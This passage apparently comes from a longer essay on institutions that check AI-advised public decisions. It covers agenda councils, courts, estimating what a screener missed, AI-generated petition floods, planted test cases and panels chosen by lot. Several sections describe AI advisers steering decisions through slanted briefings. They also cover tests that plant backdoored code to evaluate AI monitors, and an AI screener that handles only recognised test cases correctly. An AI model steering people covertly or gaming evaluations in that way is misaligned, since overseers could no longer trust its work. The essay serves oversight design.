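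A body that chooses its cases may also choose how many to take. The US Supreme Court decided more than 160 cases a year in the 1980s but only 56 with signed opinions in the 2024 term, according to SCOTUSblog. Buehler (2026), in *Supreme Court Caseload Hits 160-Year Low*, reports that the next term's argued caseload was the smallest since the Civil War, and that some lawyers blame the court's culture more than its growing number of emergency appeals. Congress had also abolished most of the court's mandatory appeals in 1988. A proportional decline would reduce the unassisted body's decisions from 100 to 35. A law could require the body to decide its full number of questions, though a reluctant body could choose easy ones.

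### A separate council of citizens

Members have less reason to select questions strategically if other people will decide them. The German-speaking region of Belgium, with about 80,000 inhabitants, has separated these two roles since 2019. A permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people chooses the topics, and a separate, randomly selected assembly of 25 to 50 people deliberates on each one. The council's members come from earlier assemblies and serve for 18 months. They can take up proposals from the parliament, the government, or any citizen who collects 100 signatures. The first assembly dealt with conditions in nursing and elderly care.

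The council also tracks what happens to the recommendations. The regional parliament has to discuss them in public and give reasons if it rejects one, so politicians can't just ignore an awkward answer. The politicians also have much less control over the question than the government of British Columbia had.

However, the Belgian council chooses from a short list. If 24 people each worked 20 eight-hour days a year and read a summary every five minutes, they would get through about 46,000 entries, less than 5% of the running example's register. Somebody else would have to shorten the register first, and most of the 1,470 bits would pass to that person. The council could keep some of the bits by writing the shortlisting criteria itself and changing them without warning.

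Council members recruited from former members know what a panel can handle in 20 days, but they may also be people who enjoyed the experience and share the institution's habits. Filling a third of the seats from the general population would help. Even then, council members would use AI between meetings like everyone else, so an AI adviser that persuaded many people that a topic was boring could keep it off the agenda without interfering with the selection process.

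### A court for disputed cases

Federal countries have long had to settle which level of government may deal with a subject, and their courts have developed tests for judging a law by its substance rather than its label. In Canada, where criminal law is a federal matter, judges ask what a law is about in its "pith and substance". In 1989 Nova Scotia banned abortions outside hospitals, presenting the ban as a measure against privatised health care. The Supreme Court of Canada struck it down in 1993. From the debates in the provincial legislature and the timing, the court concluded that the province was really trying to stop Henry Morgentaler from opening an abortion clinic.

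The Scotland Act 1998 has a similar test. The Scottish Parliament can't pass a law that "relates to" a subject reserved for the British Parliament, and judges decide whether a law does so by examining its purpose and effects. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court let Scotland ban tobacco displays in shops. Rules on selling goods to consumers were largely reserved, but the court found that the ban's purpose was to improve public health. In 2022 the court refused to let the Scottish Parliament hold a referendum on independence. The Scottish government's lawyers had argued that the vote would be only advisory, but the court held that its political consequences would connect it closely with the future of the Union.

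Tests of purpose and effect would suit an unassisted body because they deal with the most common tricks. A judge can ask why six regional policies appeared in the same week, or whether a "standard modelling assumption" decides a question of value. The tests work less well if an adviser steered the decision, since the official who signed the policy may have had no improper purpose and there may be no revealing debate to read. The judge would then have to rely on effects, which are harder to establish before the policy begins.

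Judges can also rule only on the cases that someone brings. A court would never see the questions that everybody had overlooked, so it can't replace a screener who searches the register. It is better suited to hearing complaints that the screener made a mistake. The Scottish system has a useful deadline for such challenges. After Parliament passes a bill, the government's law officers have four weeks to refer it to the Supreme Court before it becomes law. The ruling can take longer, and in the referendum case it came about five months after the referral.

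The court would also have to work without AI, including AI research tools and summaries. Otherwise, the advisers excluded from the screening would regain their influence on appeal. Judges also have their own interests, and a court that the national government appoints may interpret that government's powers broadly. The unassisted body and the legislature should therefore each choose some of the judges.

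### Checking what the screener left out

Checking the screener by reading a random sample of the rejected questions would usually miss wrongful rejections if there were only a few, just as a random audit usually misses steered conclusions when they are rare.

A second screener, working separately, gives much more information. Suppose that a team of people finds 80 questions that belong on the docket, an AI system finds 75, and 60 questions appear on both lists. The AI has found three quarters of the people's 80. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its own 75 are also about three quarters of the total, so there are

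$$\frac{80 \times 75}{60} = 100$$

such questions altogether. The two lists contain 95 different ones, which means that both screeners missed about five. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in the next catch.

The estimate is too low if both screeners have the same blind spot, which will happen if the people consult the model they are supposed to check. But the comparison suggests a reasonable role for AI. A system that reads all 1,000,000 entries may notice connections between regional policies that no human reader would. It could nominate questions for, say, 20 of the 100 places, while only people could reject a question. A biased system could still waste those 20 places, but it couldn't keep anything off the docket.

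### The wording and order of questions

Someone has to word each question on the docket. "Should hospitals let an AI system decide which patients to treat first?" and "Should hospitals keep a slower method of deciding which patients to treat first?" could describe the same choice. In Britain, the Electoral Commission tests referendum questions on members of the public. In 2013 it advised against asking Scots "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" because "Do you agree" encouraged people to say yes, and the Scottish government dropped the phrase. An unassisted body could have a similar tester, and its members should be able to rewrite a question on the first day.

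Even a neutrally worded question can offer too few choices. O'Flynn and Sood note that deliberative polls usually ask participants to rate fixed proposals on a scale, which leaves little room for concerns the organisers didn't think of. They suggest asking more open questions. The body could go further and reserve an early session for the question "What should we have been asked?"

The order of votes can decide the result too. Suppose 50 members are choosing between a ban on AI advisers in schools, a licensing system and no regulation:

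- 17 prefer the ban, then licensing, then no regulation.
- 17 prefer licensing, then no regulation, then the ban.
- 16 prefer no regulation, then the ban, then licensing.

The ban beats licensing by 33 votes to 17, licensing beats no regulation by 34 to 16, and no regulation beats the ban by 33 to 17. If the members first vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third option always wins. A chair who knows the members' preferences can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes.

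Circular preferences like these may be uncommon after good deliberation. In a 2013 analysis of deliberative polls, Christian List and colleagues found that discussion tended to bring participants closer to ranking the options along a common scale, such as from strict to lenient. If everyone ranks the options that way, such circles can't arise. Asking members to rank all the options at once would show whether a circle exists. If it does, they could discuss the matter further or choose the order of votes by lot.

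The order in which a panel discusses different *subjects* also matters. O'Flynn and Sood point out that an organisation that opposes immigration could pair immigrants' rights with terrorism, while one that favours it could pair them with the global movement of capital. They cite evidence from one deliberative poll that the order of topics may have affected what participants learned and how their views changed. Giving each panel a single question avoids this problem. Where questions belong together, half the panels could discuss them in reverse order.

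### Floods of petitions

Letting citizens petition the body directly would limit the screener's power, because she could no longer ignore a subject that many people wanted the body to consider. But AI makes it very easy to write petitions. In June 2025 the board of the Los Angeles area's air-quality agency voted down rules to phase out gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the campaign had used an AI-powered platform, and some of the people the agency contacted knew nothing about the comments submitted in their names.

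Fake comments are older than language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments the American communications regulator received about internet rules in 2017 were fake, and that one college student had submitted more than seven million. Those comments were often easy to spot because they repeated the same few texts or used invented names, but a language model can give each one a different story.

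A flood of petitions can also get the process shut down for everyone. The volunteers who maintain curl, a program that transfers data between computers, used to pay for reports of security flaws. They ended the payments in January 2026, after a surge of AI-generated reports about flaws that didn't exist. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports they received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. Someone who wanted to keep citizens' questions from the unassisted body might find it easier to cause such a shutdown than to argue against the right to petition.

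The cost of petitioning used to help people judge how much a petitioner cared about a question. Lupia (1992) modelled referendums in which voters are unsure what the proposer wants, but can learn from credible endorsements and from how expensive it is to get a measure onto the ballot. If a company spends €1 million to get a question before the public, people can infer that it expects to gain more than that from the answer. They can't infer how much anyone cares from a petition that an AI system wrote in ten seconds.

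A fee would deter some fake petitions, but it would also exclude people with little money. The Supreme Court charges $300 to file a case and waives the fee for people who can't afford it, as it did for 2,527 of its 3,856 filings in the 2024 term. If two thirds of petitioners could claim a waiver, a fee wouldn't stop many fake petitions. Requiring signatures in person would stop more of them, because an adviser able to write a million petitions still can't easily send a thousand people to a town hall.

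Counting people instead of texts also helps. The organisers could treat 20,000 letters with the same demand as one request with 20,000 supporters, then telephone 200 of them. If 60 had never heard of the request, about 30% of the names would be false, give or take six percentage points. A campaign could still split its demand into many slightly different requests, so each person should be allowed only one signature a year.

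None of this deals with sincere petitioners who got their idea from an adviser. They have the same right to be heard as anyone else, and AI may help people who write badly make a good case. But if petitions filled the whole docket, a popular adviser could set much of the agenda by suggesting topics. Capping petitions at perhaps 30 places would leave the rest for questions nobody had campaigned for.

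### Who may change the rule?

A government that can rewrite the jurisdiction rule can take a question away from the body without evading the rule. In 1868 the US Congress took away the Supreme Court's power to hear a type of appeal while the court was considering such an appeal. It came from William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor whom the army had arrested, and Congress feared that the justices would use it to strike down the laws for governing the defeated South. The court accepted the change and dismissed his case.

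Procedural changes can have the same effect without formally altering the jurisdiction. In December 2015 Poland's new government passed a law that required the Constitutional Tribunal to hear most cases in the order they arrived, with 13 of its 15 judges present. Challenges to the government's recent laws would have had to wait behind the backlog. The tribunal ruled in March 2016 that the law was unconstitutional, and the government refused to publish the ruling.

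A small technical adjustment would also reduce how much the body decides. With the distribution of stakes assumed earlier, raising the stakes threshold tenfold, from 390 to 3,900 times the average, would cut its docket from 100 questions to about seven. Halving its budget would halve the number of questions it decides. If legislators rely on AI advisers, one of those advisers could suggest such a change and make a good argument that it would save money.

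Letting the body define its own jurisdiction would remove that danger but allow it to claim any question it liked. German lawyers call this power *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the competence to decide on one's own competence. If the body's rulings were binding, nobody could lawfully stop it. Its limit of 100 decisions a year offers some protection, but 100 well-chosen decisions would be enough to set a country's most important policies.

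It seems better to require both the legislature and the body to agree, with a delay. Sweden amends its constitution through two identical votes in parliament with a general election between them, so voters can remove the supporters of a change before it takes effect. Any proposal to alter the jurisdiction rule, the number of places or the choice of screener could also go to the body automatically, so that no screener has to decide whether it is important enough. The budget needs the same protection, though it could rise with prices without a vote.

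There should be a way to change the rule, because a permanent rule would be a form of lock-in. People may find out that advisers are more trustworthy than they feared, or discover a kind of steering that the existing categories don't cover. But if both institutions have to agree to a change, either can block a needed reform, and the body may be reluctant to give up its own powers. Citizens could have the right to settle such a deadlock by referendum, which would also give them the final control that Dahl wanted. Many of them would ask an AI adviser how to vote, so the body could at least send every voter a short statement of its own, written without AI help.

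## Do the rules work better in combination?

Each of the four rules has a different weakness, so a society might do better by dividing the body's 100 places among them than by relying on one. The table compares the rules on harm, load and evasion, using the running example and the same assumed distribution of stakes.

| Rule | Harm covered | Load | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | About 0.01% of all stakes, but a fair picture of the whole register | Always fits | High for a conclusion on the register, low for anyone who can keep it off |
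| Stakes threshold | Up to 28% of all stakes, or 18% if estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten | Can double in a crisis | Low: shade an estimate or split the decision |
| Irreversibility | Harm that people couldn't correct later, unless many small decisions cause it together | Fits only if minor decisions are exempt | Moderate: build in stages, promise an exit or invent a deadline |
| Reserved subjects | Values that govern many later conclusions | Light: about five reviews a year, plus disputes | Very low: call the question technical |

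A tactic that evades one rule often brings the question under another. Splitting a national policy into six regional ones can keep each below the stakes threshold, but it puts six entries in the lottery instead of one. The first stage of a dam may look reversible, but the whole dam exceeds the stakes threshold. An adviser can keep a discount rate off the list of reserved subjects by calling it a standard assumption, but if a large railway depends on that rate, the body will examine both together. Someone who invents a deadline to avoid asking for approval still leaves an entry on the register, and if the lottery picks it a year later, the body can check whether the deadline was real.

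Keeping a decision off the register works better. The lottery can't draw it, and it usually escapes the threshold too, because the screener searches the same list. This is less useful for hiding irreversible acts, because people can see that a forest has been cleared even if nobody registered the decision.

A slight bias in every conclusion can go undetected under all four rules if the briefing has the same bias. Each conclusion is small, reversible and not about a basic value, so only the lottery can select it. An audit would normally reveal the bias through the pattern of the body's disagreements with the assisted conclusions, but a slanted briefing can erase that pattern. Suppose that on evenly balanced questions, an adviser leads its users to favour companies over workers 60% of the time. A panel with a fair briefing favours companies half the time. In 30% of cases ($0.6 \times 0.5$)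 the adviser's users favour companies and the panel favours workers, and in 20% ($0.4 \times 0.5$) the reverse happens. After enough cases, somebody would notice the difference. But if the briefing also moves the panel to 60%, both figures become 24% ($0.6 \times 0.4$), and the difference disappears. This could happen without anyone planning it if the briefing relied on sources that the same adviser had helped to write.

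### Dividing up the 100 places

One possible allocation is:

- 40 places for the questions with the highest estimated stakes
- 15 for irreversible decisions
- 5 for basic values
- 30 for questions drawn at random from the 10,000 ranked just below the stakes threshold
- 10 for questions that the body chooses itself

Under the assumed distribution, giving up 60 of the threshold's 100 places loses little, because the top 40 questions hold nearly 25% of all the stakes, compared with 28% for the top 100. If the stakes are more evenly spread, with the top fifth of questions holding 60% of the total, the body's share falls from about 5% to 4%, a proportionally larger loss.

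The lottery for the next 10,000 questions makes it harder to avoid review by understating a question's stakes. With only 40 places, the threshold for automatic review rises to about 850 times the average stakes, and the lottery covers questions from there down to about seven times the average. A person whose question really has 1,000 times the average stakes can avoid automatic review by understating them by a little over 15%. To avoid the lottery as well, he would have to understate them by a factor of about 140, and an understatement that large is much easier to challenge.

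Most people would probably settle for the band, because the chance of selection there is small. Suppose that 20 questions are in it only because someone understated their stakes. Each draw has a 0.2% chance of picking one of them, so the chance that 30 draws include at least one is

$$1-0.998^{30} \approx 6\%$$

in a year, and about 45% over ten years if there are 20 such questions every year. If the body recognises the problem only 30% of the time, these figures fall to about 2% and 16%.

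Organisers could improve the odds by weighting this lottery by estimated stakes. People who understate an estimate tend to stop just below the threshold, as the Czech procurement officials did. If all 20 questions had estimates of 800 times the average stakes, a weighted draw would have about an 80% chance of picking at least one of them in a single year. If the estimates were only 50 times the average, the chance would drop to about 10%, but someone would then have to defend an estimate at least 17 times too low.

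The quotas need some flexibility. If 25 irreversible proposals arrive in a year, the ten over quota can't wait until the following year, so their places would have to come from the lottery. But then someone could shrink the lottery by submitting dubious irreversible proposals. A guaranteed minimum of perhaps 20 random draws would limit this, and in quiet years unused places in other categories could go to the lottery.

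### Making a discovery count

A 6% chance of discovery won't deter anyone if the only consequence is that the body decides one question properly. Each question in the band has a 0.3% chance of selection in an unweighted draw, so deterring someone who understated just one would take a penalty of more than 330 times the gain. Someone responsible for understating all 20 has the 6% chance, and the penalty would have to be about 17 times the year's total gain. If investigators could trace everything the same person had understated over ten years, a penalty of about 2.2 times the total gain would be enough, or six times if only 30% of the understated questions drawn were recognized.

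When the body finds a question whose stakes were understated, the most important response is therefore to search for others. Investigators should look up other entries from the same office and adviser, have people estimate their stakes again, and reopen the ones that belonged above the threshold. They should also allow for honest mistakes. Any question that belongs above the threshold but appears in the band has an estimate that is too low, so looking only at such questions would make every adviser seem dishonest. A fair test would take 20 of the adviser's estimates from the whole register. If honest errors are equally likely in either direction, 18 or more of an honest adviser's 20 errors would be too low in only about one test in 5,000.

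The unassisted body's findings should also come, from the start, with a named official to fix the problem and a deadline. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, secretly tests its checkpoints with simulated bombs and other forbidden items. In 2015 it set up a process to deal with the weaknesses these tests revealed. Its earlier procedures had been scattered among offices, with too little accountability, but the new process had no clear deadlines, according to *TSA Covert Testing* (2019), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Inspectors submitted nine weaknesses, and by September 2018 the TSA had formally resolved none of them through the process, according to Defense Daily. GAO reported that the government later added time frames and a step for assigning someone to lead the work on each weakness.

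### Planted test cases

Organisers could use *planted test cases*, questions they have deliberately steered or misclassified, to measure how often the screener and the body recognise a problem.

The screener is easy to test. Organisers can write an entry for a policy with very high stakes, describe the stakes as modest, see whether she notices, and withdraw the entry before it takes up any of the body's time. Each test of the body itself uses one of its places, so a society might run only ten a year. If members recognised six out of 20 steered cases after two years, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, which is still better than a guess. Organisers should also plant some honest cases, because a panel that suspected everything would pass every test made up only of steered ones.

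Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar measure for AI companies. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and count how many get past both the software monitors and the human reviewers. This tests the monitors and reviewers together, and it also covers work that nobody monitors. Apollo Research has already planted flaws to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. If the unassisted body's screener forwards 60% of planted cases and the members recognise 30% of those, the system catches only 18%.

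Airport X-ray machines add images of fictional guns and explosives to pictures of passengers' bags. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) explains that staff who spot too few of them in a month have to take more training. The TSA also uses the results to adjust the tests, replacing images that almost everyone spots and checking whether those that people often miss are unrealistically hard. But the tests only help if they keep running, and in 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported no results, which the agency blamed partly on software problems with new machines.

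American medical laboratories also have to analyse test samples whose contents they don't know. CDC's *Regulations and Interpretive Guidelines for Laboratories and Laboratory Services* require them to treat these samples the same way as patients' specimens. The analyst and the laboratory's director have to sign a statement that they did so, according to FindLaw's *Condition*, a copy of the federal rule. The statement is necessary because the laboratory knows which samples are tests.

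People often behave differently when they know or suspect that they are being tested. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that normally analyse a sample once but analyse a test sample several times and report the average. Some reportedly stop other work to concentrate on the test. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that open tests may overstate the accuracy of forensic examiners. The Houston Forensic Science Center tries to avoid this by disguising tests as ordinary cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that staff first studied how evidence normally reached each section, so that their test cases would look real.

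Covert tests are hard to keep secret. When a contractor repeated the TSA's covert tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than when local staff ran the tests. GAO later found likely reasons. At one airport the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests, and at another the testers hid the forbidden items in the same bag every time. An unassisted panel could pick up similar clues, such as an unfamiliar drafter or a policy that no newspaper has mentioned. It would be safer for outsiders to run the tests and adapt real decisions from other countries. Even then, the results would probably overstate the panel's performance somewhat. An AI screener could also learn to recognise planted cases and handle only those correctly.

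Testers also have to look for the right problems. The TSA's risk assessment for 2016 listed 20 kinds of attack that could come through the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios its operations office planned for the following year tested those lanes. For the unassisted body, slanted briefings should be among the first problems tested. Organisers could toss a coin to decide which way a planted briefing leans, as Anthropic's researchers did with their agent. If panels then chose the option their briefing favoured much more than half the time, the organisers would know that briefings can steer panels, but not whether any real briefing had done so.

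### Separate bodies for separate jobs

A society could also divide the work among several groups, so that nobody who chooses a question also drafts the options or decides the answer. *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (Bouricius, 2013) proposes such a system for making laws. (*Sortition* means choosing people by lot.) Bouricius argues that a single body can't meet all the demands people make of it. For example, long terms let members learn a subject, while short terms make corruption harder and give more people a turn.

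| Body | Its job | Athenian model |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda Council | Chooses topics | Council of 500 |
| Interest Panels, with about 12 volunteers each | Draft proposals | Any citizen who wished could propose a law |
| Review Panel, with perhaps 150 members | Holds hearings and turns the drafts into a bill | Council of 500 |
| Policy Jury, with at least 400 members | Hears both sides and votes on one bill | Legislative Panels and People's Courts |
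| Rules Council | Sets procedures for the others | None named |
| Oversight Council | Deals with complaints about biased staff | None named |

All of these bodies except the Interest Panels would draw their members by lottery. The numbers are for an American state or a country, and Bouricius suggests a city could start with only some of the bodies.

In Athens, bodies chosen by lot did much of the work of governing alongside the open assembly, whose meeting place held only 6,000 to 8,000 of the city's 30,000 to 60,000 citizens. A council of 500 prepared the assembly's business. After a reform in 402 BCE, the assembly could no longer pass laws itself and could only call for a panel of 1,001 randomly chosen citizens over 30 to decide on them. Courts of 501 or more, also chosen by lot, could overturn the assembly's decrees. Bouricius quotes the historian Mogens Herman Hansen, who thought that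 considering a law twice gave people time to recover from a skilled orator. The same delay could help against a persuasive AI.

Athens also excluded women and kept slaves, as Bouricius acknowledges. *Selection by Lot and Democracy* argues more generally that people who want to revive sortition aren't aware enough of how complex the Athenian model was.

The Rules Council would be a particularly good candidate for an unassisted body, because its members would set procedures without knowing which future proposals those procedures would help or hurt. Bouricius also has it set the number of signatures a petition needs, because an Agenda Council might set the number too high to protect its own power. The Interest Panels would be harder to keep unassisted. Bouricius expects many of them to work together online, and nobody could stop volunteers at home from asking a chatbot for a draft. If the later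 bodies could only choose among those drafts, AI would still have shaped their options.

Policy Juries would listen to a presentation for each side and then vote by secret ballot without discussing the bill. The lack of discussion protects jurors from group pressure and dominant speakers, but it is a drawback for a body that is supposed to detect steering. Suppose each of 50 members has an independent 5% chance of noticing that a briefing is slanted. There is a 92% chance that at least one will notice, and with discussion that member could tell the others. Without discussion, only two or three members on average would vote knowing about the slant. Letting jurors send written questions to the presenters might be a reasonable compromise.

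The juries would also be expensive. For 100 questions a year, juries of 400 that met for four days each would cost about €272 million at the French rate, compared with €34 million for panels of 50. Jurors only have to listen and vote, so one day might be enough for a simple question. If every question were simple, the juries would cost €68 million.

### Two panels on one question

A cheaper way to check a ruling is to give the same question to two panels that can't communicate with each other. Bouricius mentions that Luigi Bobbio, a specialist in deliberative democracy, suggested holding two citizens' juries on one topic, one of activists and the other of randomly chosen people. For an unassisted body, two random panels would better test whether a ruling depended on who happened to be chosen.

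Agreement is good evidence only if the panels make their mistakes independently. Suppose that a question has a right answer and each panel finds it 70% of the time. Two independent panels will agree 58% of the time, and when they do, they will be right with probability

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} \approx 84\%.$$

Now suppose that both panels read the same briefing, which is slanted enough to mislead them both in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, each panel is right 87.5% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 70%. The panels now agree more often, in 83% of cases, but their agreement is much less informative because their shared answer is right in only 74% of those cases. The panels therefore need separate briefings by people who haven't worked together, though the writers will still have grown up reading much the same books and news.

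Disagreement between panels is also ambiguous. On a question that splits the population 55% to 45%, two panels of 50 will reach opposite majorities about 28% of the time by chance. The organisers should compare the votes and the reasons as well as the verdicts. If one panel votes 27 to 23 and the other 24 to 26, they have hardly disagreed. Votes of 40 to 10 and 12 to 38 would suggest that a briefing or a forceful member had made the difference.

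Keeping the panels from conferring requires a serious penalty. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, warns medical laboratories that they may lose their federal certificates if they discuss test results with each other before the deadline. Panel members could lose their seats for a similar breach. Duplicating ten questions a year would take ten of the body's places, which seems worthwhile for rulings on basic values and for the few largest decisions.

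### The case for one simple rule

Each added rule creates another boundary to argue about. A new dam might count as high-stakes, irreversible, or a question about what people owe to future generations. If it takes one of the 15 irreversible places, another irreversible proposal has to wait, but if it takes one of the 40 high-stakes places, the question ranked 40th drops into the lottery. Someone could therefore try to keep one question out by arguing about how to classify another.

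Several rules can also make everyone less careful. If four screeners each have an independent 50% chance of catching a dangerous question, they will all miss it only 6% of the time. But if each expects the others to catch it and her chance drops to 20%, they will all miss it 41% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% for one careful screener. Each can also say afterwards that the question was someone else's responsibility.

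Combining the rules also spreads the body's small capacity more thinly. If the body finds no steering in 30 random cases, the true share could still be nearly 10%, compared with about 3% after 100 clean cases, and this limit applies only to the band the cases came from. If panels disagree with 30% of assisted conclusions, 30 cases a year would produce only nine disagreements, so collecting the 30 needed for the pattern test described earlier would take more than three years. Planted cases and duplicate panels would leave even fewer cases for these checks.

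The best single rule is probably a lottery in which each decision's chance of selection is proportional to a published figure, such as its cost or the number of people it affects. If that figure tracked the stakes perfectly, 100 draws would give the body roughly 20% of all the stakes, not far below the 25% from the 40 high-stakes places. With no threshold to stay below, halving an estimate would only roughly halve the chance of selection for most questions. Splitting a decision into six would achieve almost nothing, because the parts together would have about the same chance as the whole. Anyone could repeat the calculation to confirm that the organisers had followed the rule, whereas checking the mixed docket would require a citizen to judge how screeners had classified thousands of questions, or ask an AI to do it.

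However, a published figure would miss some important questions, such as whether a teacher may wear a headscarf. The lottery might also go decades without drawing a question about how much future generations count. Irreversible decisions are the strongest reason for an exception, because an execution or an extinction may happen before the lottery draws the question.
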